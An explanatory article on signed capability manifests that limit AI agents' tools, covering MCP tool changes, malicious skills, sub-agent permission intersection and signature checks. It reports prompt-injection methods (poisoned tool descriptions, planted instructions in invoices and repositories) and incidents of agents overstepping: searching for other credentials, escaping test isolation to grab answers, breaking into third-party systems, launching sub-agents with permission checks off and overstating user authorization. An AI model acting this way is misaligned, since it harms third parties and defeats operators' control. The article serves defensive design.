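# Signed Capability Manifests for AI Agents: Fixed Permissions, Change Detection and Renewed Approval

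## AI agents, their tools and how they gain new powers

A capability manifest is a signed, versioned list of the tools and permissions that an AI agent may use. The organization that runs the agent fixes the list during setup, and any tool or permission added later needs new approval before the agent may use it. Similarly, a mobile app declares that it needs the camera, and the phone's owner agrees or refuses. Agents need this kind of control because their powers tend to grow after approval, sometimes through an attack and very often through ordinary software updates.

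An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it act. By itself, the model only produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. A tool is a function outside the model that an agent can call in this way.

A hypothetical accounts agent at a mid-sized company has three tools: `read_invoice` opens an invoice from the company's document store, `lookup_supplier` fetches a supplier's record, and `send_report` emails a summary, but only to the accounts team's address. Every morning the agent reads the new invoices, compares them with the supplier records and reports any mismatches. It cannot pay anyone, edit a supplier's bank details or email anyone outside the company, and whoever approved it relied on those limits.

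### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers now download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). The protocol connects servers, which offer tools, to a client, the software around the model that passes on its calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, describes the exchange, which runs as follows for the accounts agent.

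1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server replies with a tool definition for each one: a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. For `send_report` the schema might require a subject line and a text.
2. The client places these definitions in front of the model, together with the user's request.
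3. The model produces a proposed call, consisting of a tool's name and the arguments to go with it.
4. The client sends the call to the server. The server runs the function and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

The model never accesses the mail system directly. Each call goes through the client, which can refuse it. The specification recommends that a person also always be able to refuse a call, and that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model. The protocol does not require either measure or prescribe a particular way of involving the user.

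The model chooses tools largely by their descriptions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), who catalogue 38 threats to the protocol in *MCP-38*, point out that a description is free text, which the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems never see. The client uses a tool's definition as a description of an interface, but for the model it works almost as an instruction, and a hostile author can write it to exploit this.

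The specification also lets a server change its list of tools over time and tailor it to the client's credentials, so that a client with more powerful credentials sees more tools. A server that supports change notices should send one to every subscribed client, but the notice only indicates that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and find the difference itself. Each list also comes with a freshness period, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Clients may keep using a stored copy until that period ends, according to Model Context Protocol's notes on the new version.

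*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that the protocol has no mechanism to force renewed approval when a tool's definition changes. Whoever writes the client decides whether to ask again. MCP also does not require cryptographic proof of who runs a server or that its content is intact. Shen and colleagues observe that trust rests on the server's address, which stays the same when the tools behind it change.

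### Authority and skill

In a capability manifest, "capability" means authority, in the form of a tool together with the limits on its use. AI companies mostly use the word for what a model is good at, and the MCP specification uses it for the protocol features that a server supports. Authority is separate from skill. The model inside the accounts agent probably knows a good deal about bank transfers and could fill in a payment form correctly, but it has no capability to pay because it has no payment tool. A much weaker model with that tool would have the capability, even if it used the tool badly.

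This also makes a manifest feasible, because a list of three tools and one email address fits on a single page, while nobody can list everything a modern model knows how to do.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, traces how authority moves through an agent system. It passes from the user who sets a task to the model that plans it, then to the tools that carry it out, and finally to the files and accounts the tools act on. The authority can grow at each handover. The review compares the agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose employer limits the delegate's authority and plans for recovery when something goes wrong.

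Limiting an agent's authority requires four ideas from computer security. Least privilege means giving a program only the authority its task requires, which is why `send_report` can reach only one address. An allowlist specifies the only actions a program may take. A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file or message. Changing even one character produces a different string, so comparing two hashes shows whether a tool definition has changed. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign that exact document. Hashes and signatures don't show whether a document's contents are sensible.

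### New tools and altered tools

The accounts agent starts with three tools and could gain more powers in at least six ways. The simplest is for a server to add a tool. The server that offers `lookup_supplier` today may also offer `update_supplier` next month, and the next time the client fetches the tool list, it passes both definitions to the model. The agent can then change the bank details used for the company's payments, even though nobody has attacked the system.

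Additions like this are routine. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published histories of 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions. The average number of tools per server tended to rise across versions, as did the number of arguments and the length of the descriptions, and new tools were among the most common changes. The study is good evidence of how often a client would meet a tool list that differs from the approved one, though not of malice, since the changes reflect developers' normal work. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of 177,436 tools in which the share that can change something in the outside world, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

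An approved tool may also change while keeping its name. Liu and colleagues found that, between the servers' first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Many such edits are harmless. In an example from the test suite that the researchers built on these patterns, a railway-ticket tool is revised to accept a minimum price. If `send_report` gained an optional field for a second recipient, that edit would also add only one argument, but it would let an agent send company data to a stranger.

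A widening is a change that lets a tool do something its approved version did not allow. A rug pull is a harmful change that a publisher makes to a tool after its users have approved it. Acharya and Gupta also describe a slow version, in which a server expands a tool a little each session so that no single step seems worth questioning. None of the three security benchmarks they compared tests for this slow version.

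### Skills, settings, credentials and sub-agents

A client can detect a new tool or a changed definition by comparing the tool list it fetches with the approved one. But an agent can also gain authority in ways that don't change the list.

One way to give an agent new powers is to install a skill, which is a package of written instructions, often with small programs attached, that adds a routine or some expertise. An MCP server runs its own code and the agent sends it requests, whereas a skill runs on the user's machine, typically with all of the user's rights. If a skill is installed on the computer where the accounts agent works, the agent may be able to do whatever the logged-in accountant can do, even though its tool list still shows three entries.

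Public registries distribute these packages, and some of the packages are malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. Automated analysis of the code and instructions flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran those in isolated containers baited with fake keys, reviewed by hand the 762 that showed signs of misbehaving, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of the skills collected. One presented itself as a calculator but gave an outsider control of the user's machine. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The count of 157 is a minimum, because the researchers did not run skills that the automated analysis had not flagged.

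*MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claimed to run security checks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on the registry ClawHub, counting republished copies separately. The two sets may overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

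Even an honest skill can be a concern, because it may hold far more authority than its job requires. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore separates a skill's intent from the authority it exposes. A manifest helps more with excess authority than with malice, because it lists permissions that a reviewer can check but doesn't reveal the intent behind them.

An agent may also gain new powers by changing its own settings. If its permission rules are kept in a file and it can write files, it may be able to rewrite the rules. A flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, became public on August 12, 2025. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, an entry in the security company's database, Copilot could modify a project's files, including a settings file, without the user's approval, and an attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in source code. Microsoft scored the flaw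 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the post that describes the discovery, presents the flaw as one example of agents being able to change their own security settings, a pattern it calls "not uncommon". A capability manifest stored in a folder that the agent can write to would carry the same risk.

Credentials are harder to deal with because whoever holds one has the authority that goes with it, regardless of what a manifest lists. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, describes an entry from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. An agent met a login error partway through a task and looked for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

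In a more serious case, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 made its assigned target unreachable during a security exercise and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup kept it from stopping. It reached the open internet and entered a third party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise. There it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator rights. Those rights came from a system that the test's designers did not run, and they would not have appeared on any list of the agent's own tools.

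The sixth route is delegation. Some agents can start sub-agents to do part of a job. If a sub-agent has looser limits, the parent can use it to do things the parent isn't allowed to do directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 very occasionally launched sub-agents with permission checks switched off. In other rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. That rate is low, but it covers only what the monitoring caught, and it could still mean dozens of cases in a million completions.

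Delegation also obscures who requested a task. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in Claude Code receives its parent agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so a task the user never wanted looks fully authorized to the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore runs a check at handover, while it is still apparent that the parent agent chose the task.

### Three sources of trouble

The same route can serve quite different causes, and a defense that works against one may do nothing about another.

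A hostile publisher writes the harmful tool, skill or update itself, as with the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed to be malicious. A client that has stored the hash of an approved definition will detect when the publisher replaces that definition. A signature ties each version to a particular key, but a publisher can sign malicious code as easily as good code.

Injected instructions arrive in content the agent reads during a task. An invoice might contain a line telling the agent to send the supplier list to an outside address. The model reads the invoice and the user's request as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably tell data from commands. Shen and colleagues describe an incident from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, the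 text got it to pass on data from private repositories. They cite the incident as an example of chaining tools that are each harmless on their own.

Comparing hashes would not have detected that attack, because an attack through content can succeed without changing any definition. Least privilege limits the damage. An accounts agent that can write only to a single team address cannot send the supplier list to anyone else, provided that something enforces the limit. Chen and colleagues sketch the opposite case, a coding agent that holds all of its developer's rights. A single planted message is enough to make it leak the developer's credentials and destroy the project's history, and the log shows a series of ordinary-looking tool calls.

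An agent can also overstep without an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes several ways this happens. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but takes steps the user would not approve. An agent may also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time.

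In 2026, several AI agents went beyond the limits of tests of their hacking ability. Scientific American reported that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model with the usual safeguards loosened when the agent escaped an environment that the company had meant to isolate. It then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to obtain the hidden answers to the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a research model that could not reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. At one point in its run, the same model recognized that a cloud account was unrelated to the exercise and stopped the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned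 actions in its own cyber tests, 15 of them by an agent running Claude Mythos 5.

These agents were told to attack something, so their conduct is a poor guide to how often an accounts agent would misbehave. It does show that an agent working toward an assigned goal may use access that nobody meant it to have. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that in one of Anthropic's exercises, the model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access and was given no limits on what it could touch, and it treated the real systems it met as part of the game. A written list of permitted targets would have removed that ambiguity, but it would not have stopped an agent that was able to reach other systems. A manifest therefore needs enforcement outside the model, for example by sandboxing, which confines a program to chosen files and network addresses.

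Any of these causes can lead an agent to new powers by any of these routes. The Copilot flaw needed injected text to trigger it, but an overeager agent with the same access could edit the same file unprompted. Anthropic therefore concludes that its own product should block the dangerous action whatever prompted it. A manifest scheme likewise places a check on each route.

| Route | What it could mean for the accounts agent | Check in the scheme |
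|---|---|---|
| A server adds a tool | `update_supplier` appears beside `lookup_supplier` | The client refuses any tool missing from the manifest until someone approves it |
| An approved tool changes | `send_report` accepts a second recipient | The client compares the definition's hash with the approved one and holds back a widened tool for re-approval |
| The agent installs a skill or plugin | A package runs with the accountant's full rights | Installation counts as a new capability and needs approval; sandboxing limits what the package can reach |
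| The agent alters its own settings | The agent edits its own permission file | The altered file fails the signature check, and the enforcing software sits where the agent cannot write |
| The agent finds and uses a credential | A password in an attachment opens the payment system | Software outside the model supplies the approved credentials and blocks connections that the manifest does not list |
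| The agent starts a sub-agent | A helper starts work with an unrestricted email tool | The sub-agent receives no more than its parent's manifest allows |

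## What a capability manifest lists and when its permissions are set

Capability manifests have no common format yet. One detailed proposal is *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), a work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on December 12, 2026. Nine required fields record which agent the manifest covers, who granted the permissions, what they are, and when they start and end, along with identifiers, a version number and a signature. The manifest below follows that outline for the accounts agent and adds entries that the draft lacks for individual tools, email addresses and network destinations.

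```json
{
  "manifest_id": "accounts-manifest-0004",
  "agent_id": "accounts-agent-7d20be41",
  "version": 4,
  "issued_at": "2026-12-01",
  "expires_at": "2027-03-01",
  "tools": {
    "read_invoice": {
      "definition_hash": "sha256:4be1...",
      "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV- and six digits" }
    },
    "lookup_supplier": {
      "definition_hash": "sha256:a95f...",
      "arguments": { "supplier_id": "SUP- and five digits" }
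    },
    "send_report": {
      "definition_hash": "sha256:c07d...",
      "arguments": {
        "to": ["accounts-team@example.com"],
        "subject": "up to 120 characters",
        "text": "up to 5,000 characters"
      },
      "max_calls_per_day": 5
    }
  },
  "files": { "read": ["/invoices/2026"], "write": [] },
  "network": ["documents.example.com",
              "suppliers.example.com",
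              "mail.example.com"],
  "delegation": { "max_sub_agents": 1, "max_depth": 1 },
  "granted_by": "finance-systems.example.com",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The agent's identifier ties the manifest to one agent. Singla derives it from a hash of the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching secret key can prove to be that agent. The version number rises with every update, even one that only removes a permission. Without a version number, someone could bring back an older manifest with broader permissions and a signature that is still valid.

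The manifest lists each tool by name with the hash of its approved definition. The argument rules restrict how the agent may call the tool. In this example, `send_report` takes a recipient, a subject line and a text, and the manifest allows only one recipient. The entries for files and network destinations limit the software behind the tools, which might otherwise open a file or contact a server not named in any argument.

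The manifest works as an allowlist. In Singla's draft, a missing group of permissions grants nothing and an empty list of folders gives access to no folders, so leaving something out by mistake does not grant permission.

The manifest has an expiry date because people forget to withdraw permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with nothing in place to detect this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with authority. The accounts agent's manifest expires on March 1, so someone has to decide by then whether the agent still needs its permissions.

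The delegation entry lets the agent start one sub-agent, which may not start any of its own. The last two entries identify whoever granted the permissions and contain the signature. In the draft, the signing key must belong to the named grantor.

A manifest can only restrict what its vocabulary can express. The draft's email permissions consist of four on-off switches, for reading, writing, sending and deleting, plus a maximum number of recipients per message. An operator could limit the accounts agent to one recipient per message but couldn't specify who that is, so the agent could still send the supplier list to a stranger.

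### Who writes the manifest

Several kinds of document are called "manifests" or something similar, and different people write them. A publisher's manifest lists what a tool server needs to work. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) propose in *AgentBound* that every MCP server come with one. A mail server's manifest might list outgoing network access and permission to read the setting that holds a password.

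An operator's manifest, like the example above, lists what a particular agent may use. The organization that runs the agent writes it and can make it far narrower than the publisher's list. Publishers have a reason to request broad permissions, because a server breaks when it lacks a permission it needs, and its users complain.

People and other agents can read what an agent offers in its public description, often called an agent card. The accounts agent's card might advertise invoice checking. The card grants no access, and readers can't rely on it as a list of the agent's limits.

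The "behavior certificates" in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) can come from an agent's developer, or the organization that uses the agent can inspect the agent and sign its own certificate. An organization that accepts the developer's certificate without reading it lets an outsider decide what the agent may do on its systems.

In the design by Bühler and colleagues, the publisher's manifest limits the kinds of access a server can have, and the user fills in the local details when the server starts. For example, the manifest may list only file reading, and the user then picks the folder. The software stops the server if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't include.

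### How much detail a permission needs

The approver of the accounts agent meant to let the agent send a specific report to a specific address, which is a narrower permission than "may send email". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels, including the tools an agent can see, the arguments it supplies and the data it gets back. The table shows permissions for `send_report` at four levels of detail.

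| Level of detail | What the manifest permits | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Use of the mail server | Call any other tool on that server, including one that forwards the whole inbox |
| Tool name | Use of `send_report` | Send the report to any address |
| Arguments | Use of `send_report` with the team's address as the only recipient | Put anything in the text, such as suppliers' bank details |
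| Data | The same, with bank details removed from the text | Send the team a report that is wrong or leaves out a mismatch |

Tests of actual attacks support restricting arguments. Bühler and colleagues, whose manifests apply to whole servers, tested their system against a clock tool whose poisoned description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The system could not prevent this because the wallet server contacted a permitted destination and only the recipient of the money changed. A rule on the recipient argument could have caught the change.

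Finer permissions take more work to write and maintain. Data rules are the hardest to write because software that removes bank details has to recognize them in free text, whereas an address only has to be checked against a list. For the accounts agent, argument rules give the most protection for the effort, since one line limits where stolen data can go.

### From capability lists to app manifests

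The idea dates to 1966, when the computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed that an operating system keep a list of capabilities for each running program. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded what the program could do with it. A program could not access an object that wasn't on its list.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, traces agent permissions to that work but notes that classical capability systems rely on a program to hold its own capabilities and to pass on a reduced set when it delegates. An agent that can be misled by a sentence in an invoice should not be trusted to do this, so software outside the agent has to decide which capabilities it receives.

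Mobile phones brought permission lists to ordinary users, and Android enforces what each app's manifest declares. MCP defines messages and roles but has no comparable permission system, and its servers often run with all the rights of the program that started them. Bühler and colleagues therefore based their permission vocabulary on Android's.

The researchers first searched the literature for uses of AI agents and found 16, ranging from tutoring to fraud detection. They matched the actions in each use to Android permissions and compared the result with the macOS permission model, since most MCP servers run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one permission. They also added some that desktop software needs, such as reading environment variables, the named settings in which programs often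 keep passwords and keys. The final vocabulary covers files, the operating system, networks, devices such as cameras, and other resources, including location and the clipboard.

### Writing manifests from source code

Thousands of MCP servers already exist without manifests, and few developers will volunteer to write them. Bühler and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them instead. Their program reads a server's code and documentation, then lists the permissions the server needs, with a reason for each. A smaller model produces five drafts, and a larger one checks them against the code and merges them. The program rejects any permission outside the vocabulary.

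The researchers selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and could download 296. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of these need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files. A reviewer learns little from permissions this common unless the manifest also lists the specific destination, variable or folder.

For 96 of the servers, the researchers sent the manifest to the developers and asked whether it was correct and complete. Seventy-one never replied, 17 accepted the manifest as it stood, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's main accuracy figure of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21 verdicts. The result is encouraging, but the group is very small and developers who reply may not be typical.

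The developers objected to excessive permissions. One said that his server called web services and did not need to read local files. Another wanted access limited to the environment variables the server used. Nobody reported a missing permission.

A second check found the opposite pattern. Two of the researchers read the code of 48 servers and wrote manifests by hand, which took each of them eight hours. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.5%. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were permissions that the program had left out and six were ones it had added. Easy entries raised the percentage considerably, since hardly any server needs a camera or Bluetooth. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 matched the handwritten ones exactly, and the worst had four errors.

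A reviewer with little time should look for unnecessary permissions rather than missing ones. A missing permission breaks a tool, so someone soon notices, but an unnecessary one can stay in a manifest for years until an attacker uses it.

Generated manifests also have a more basic limit, because they describe what the code does, whether or not it is malicious. If a malicious server contacts its author's computer, an accurate manifest will list network access, as it would for an honest server that uses the network. In four of their tests with malicious servers, Bühler and colleagues used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions. An operator who has only the malicious version can't make that comparison and must judge whether the listed permissions make sense, such as internet access for a calculator.

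### Working out a sub-agent's manifest

When the accounts agent starts a helper, the helper needs a manifest too. Singla's draft forbids an agent from giving a helper any permission the agent itself lacks, or from loosening a limit that applies to the agent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an untested design proposal, sets the same upper bound. It adds that each delegation should have an expiry date, a way to revoke it and a record of where the authority came from.

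The simplest way to guarantee the bound is to compute the helper's manifest as an intersection:

helper's manifest = parent's manifest ∩ helper's request

The result keeps only what appears on both sides. The draft spells out this kind of calculation field by field for restricting an existing agent during a particular engagement, but it also works for sub-agents. Lists keep only their common entries, upper limits take the smaller number, and an on-off permission stays on only if both sides have it on. Text values, such as a currency or the hash of a tool definition, must match exactly.

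Suppose that the accounts agent starts a helper to check suppliers and the helper's request is too generous.

| Field | Accounts agent has | Helper requests | Helper receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | `read_invoice`, `lookup_supplier`, `send_report` | `lookup_supplier`, `update_supplier`, `send_report` | `lookup_supplier`, `send_report` |
| Recipients | Accounts team | Accounts team, outside auditor | Accounts team |
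| Emails per day | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Expiry | March 1 | June 1 | March 1 |
| Levels of sub-agents below it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The helper doesn't get `update_supplier` because its parent never had it, and it doesn't get `read_invoice` because it didn't request it. The last row follows a slightly different rule. Each handover uses up one level, so the helper can't start a helper of its own. Since an intersection can only remove permissions, a grandchild's permissions lie within the child's, which lie within the parent's, and so on however long the chain grows.

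Limits on a sub-agent can fail in two ways. First, under the draft's engagement rules, a field that the restriction omits keeps its old value. For a sub-agent, that default would grant everything the request leaves out, so a missing field should grant nothing. Second, numerical limits apply to each agent separately. If the accounts agent and its helper may each send five emails a day, together they can send ten, unless the software counts their emails against a shared allowance.

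### Fixed at setup or set for each task

The accounts agent's manifest stays the same from day to day, which many researchers consider too crude for agents with varied work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that a permission set broad enough for every task will often exceed what any one task needs. Agents use the extra permissions, and the paper cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

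Fixed rules can also miss attacks while blocking harmless actions. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested defenses for coding agents against 340 attacks. In one attack, a tool described as checking a code change also deleted a system file. A defense with hand-written fixed rules missed the deletion but refused seven harmless tool calls, including edits to source files. Joos and Pradel's own system uses a language model to assess unfamiliar actions in light of the current task. It cut the overall attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with this system and 71.47% without it.

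Coding is close to the worst case for a fixed list, because one task may need a new software package and the next may need none. An agent that checks invoices every morning follows a known pattern. The strong advantage of its fixed manifest is that a person can read all of it before the agent starts, and nothing the agent reads later can change it.

In practice, a language model writes the permissions for each task, because writing a new manifest by hand every time is tedious. One objection is that an unreliable model is then used to constrain another. *Sapien* (2026) answers that the policy-writing model can work from the user's request and the tools' documentation alone. It never sees the invoices, so text planted in an invoice can't influence it. This protection requires both the request and the documentation to be trustworthy, and a hostile publisher writes its own documentation. *Authorization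 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may yield broader permissions than the user intended.

Noyan measured the benefits and drawbacks of task-specific permissions, using invented office tasks and a design from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). The baseline agent had all 15 available permissions, each weighted by how dangerous it is. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions reduced the weighted total by 27.9%. When a small language model also predicted which permissions each task needed, the reduction was 84.4%.

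However, 23 of the 100 test tasks then lacked at least one permission they required, and the 84.4% figure includes those wrongly removed permissions as successes. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks in this way and reach a set level of precision. No configuration met both conditions. Much of the remaining excess came from a single permission to read databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive records, so finer permissions might help more than a better model.

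### Progent: automatic narrowing, approval for expansion

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent applies a change automatically if it only removes permissions, and holds it for approval if it adds any.

An exact test distinguishes narrowing a policy from expanding it. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion, including swapping one permitted recipient for another. Progent checks for expansions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. It works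 on the rules themselves, so the wording of an email or invoice cannot affect its result.

For the accounts agent, the first policy might allow `lookup_supplier` for any supplier. After the agent reads the morning's invoices from four suppliers, the model proposes limiting the tool to those four. The solver finds that this would permit no new calls, so the change takes effect. If a planted sentence leads the model to propose adding an outside address to `send_report`, the solver finds that this would permit a new call, so the change waits for a decision.

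Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of agent tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defense that removed whole tools without checking their arguments stopped fewer attacks, and agents using it completed fewer legitimate tasks.

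For these figures, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore had no effect, and the fall to 1.0% reflects how well the model writes policies. The initial policy provides most of the benefit. When it alone was used, fixed for the rest of the task, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest attack success rate of any automatic setting.

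The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer was alert to security and would never approve a malicious address. A tired accountant may do worse. However, few changes need review in Progent, since only 6% of those proposed on AgentDojo were expansions.

The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the gain from Progent is smaller with models that better resist planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defense and 0.5% with Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A policy written from tool descriptions is unlikely to block such tools.

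Later papers question how much of the decision a model should make. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead Progent's update step to relax its own limits. The solver now detects such a change, but the change would still take effect if approval were automatic. *MetaPermit* (2026) objects more generally to systems in which a language model makes the final authorization decision, and notes that one of them, Conseca, completed only 60% of 20 Linux tasks. It also criticizes fixed policies because they can't distinguish a legitimate use of a permission from a malicious one.

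Fixed and task-specific permissions can work together. Progent supports this with fixed rules that take precedence over the task's policy, so the model cannot allow anything they forbid. A signed manifest can set the same kind of limit. People review it once, and a model may then narrow it for each task without further approval. If the model narrows it too far, the accounts agent cannot finish its report. Even an attacker who completely fools the model can give the agent no more than the three tools and one address its approver accepted.

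## Signing a manifest and checking the signature

The client reads the accounts agent's limits from the manifest file and enforces them, so anyone who can edit the file can change the limits. The company therefore signs the manifest with a secret key, and the client checks the signature before letting the agent use any tool.

### Four steps from file to signature

1. The signing software leaves out the `signature` field and puts everything else into canonical form, meaning one exact sequence of bytes. Without this step, two honest programs could disagree about the same manifest. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a draft security layer for MCP, gives the example of a field `a` with the value 1.0. Node.js writes it as `{"a":1}` and Python as `{"a": 1.0}`, which have different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published specification, removes optional spaces, sorts the field names and fixes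 how numbers look.
2. The software computes a hash of the canonical text. With the common function SHA-256, the result is always 256 bits long, whatever the length of the manifest.
3. The finance systems team, which the manifest names as the grantor, uses its secret key to compute a signature from the hash. The software writes the result into the `signature` field.
4. The team publishes the signed file where the client can fetch it. The storage doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the signature travels with the file. The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, makes the same point about signed agent cards, whose signatures still hold after a client has saved a copy or a registry has passed it on.

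The canonical text of the accounts agent's manifest begins like this:

```
{"agent_id":"accounts-agent-7d20be41","delegation":{"max_depth":1,
"max_sub_agents":1},"expires_at":"2027-03-01","files":{"read":
["/invoices/2026"],"write":[]},"granted_by":"finance-systems...
```

The line breaks are only there to fit the page. If m is the whole canonical text, h its hash and s the signature, then:

h = SHA-256(m)

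s = Sign(secret key, h)

To check the manifest, the client removes the signature s, rebuilds the canonical text, recomputes the hash h and runs Verify(public key, h, s), which returns valid or invalid. The public key must come from the client's trust root, the set of public keys whose signatures it accepts. If the client took the key from the manifest, an attacker could sign a forged manifest with their own private key and include the matching public key.

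Suppose an attacker changes `accounts-team@example.com` to `accounts-team@examp1e.com`, replacing the letter l with the digit 1. A busy reviewer could easily miss the change, but it flips about half of the hash's 256 bits, so the old signature no longer matches and the client refuses the manifest. The attacker can compute the new hash but can't sign it without the secret key.

Other edits to the file have less obvious results.

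| What someone does to the manifest | What the client finds |
|---|---|
| Adds spaces or reorders the fields | Valid, because the canonical text is the same |
| Changes one letter of the address | Invalid |
| Swaps two entries in the list of network destinations | Invalid, although the permissions are the same, because the scheme preserves the order of lists |
| Changes the address and signs with a different key | The signature matches that key, but the key isn't in the trust root, so the client refuses |
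| Restores version 3 with its original signature | Valid, so only a separate check of the version number can catch it |

The signer and verifier must follow exactly the same canonical rules. One of the systems described below also sorts the entries in lists, so the swap in the third row would pass there. Developers can test their code against published examples. Those from Trusted Shops give an input, its canonical text and the expected hash, so a developer can see which step went wrong.

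### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes. The client treats this as approval by the finance systems team, which is safe only if nobody else has the key. The signature doesn't show that the team still wants this version, and if the team had listed a payment tool by mistake, the manifest would still verify.

Sharif notes that a signature shows who wrote a tool but not whether the tool is safe, so stopping malicious releases with genuine signatures requires other defenses.

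Software that checks a signed manifest can report which part of the check failed. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation of one such project, describes a bad signature and an untrusted publisher as separate verdicts. A bad signature suggests that someone altered the file, while an untrusted publisher means that the file is intact but its publisher is unknown.

The company's signature also covers the tool hashes in the manifest, so the client will detect a changed definition even if the tool's publisher has never signed anything. A publisher's signature adds evidence about where a new version came from, which helps whoever decides whether to approve it.

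A hash reveals changes only in the fields it covers. In Sharif's draft, it covers a tool's name, description, input schema and, optionally, its author's web address. An MCP tool definition can also have a title, an output schema and annotations, which are hints such as "this tool only reads data". A publisher could add that hint to a tool that writes data without changing the hash, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run the tool without asking. An operator should therefore hash the whole definition.

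### ETDI: signed tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an add-on to MCP in which publishers sign the definition of every tool. A signed definition contains the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. It can also state what the user must have, such as a paid subscription.

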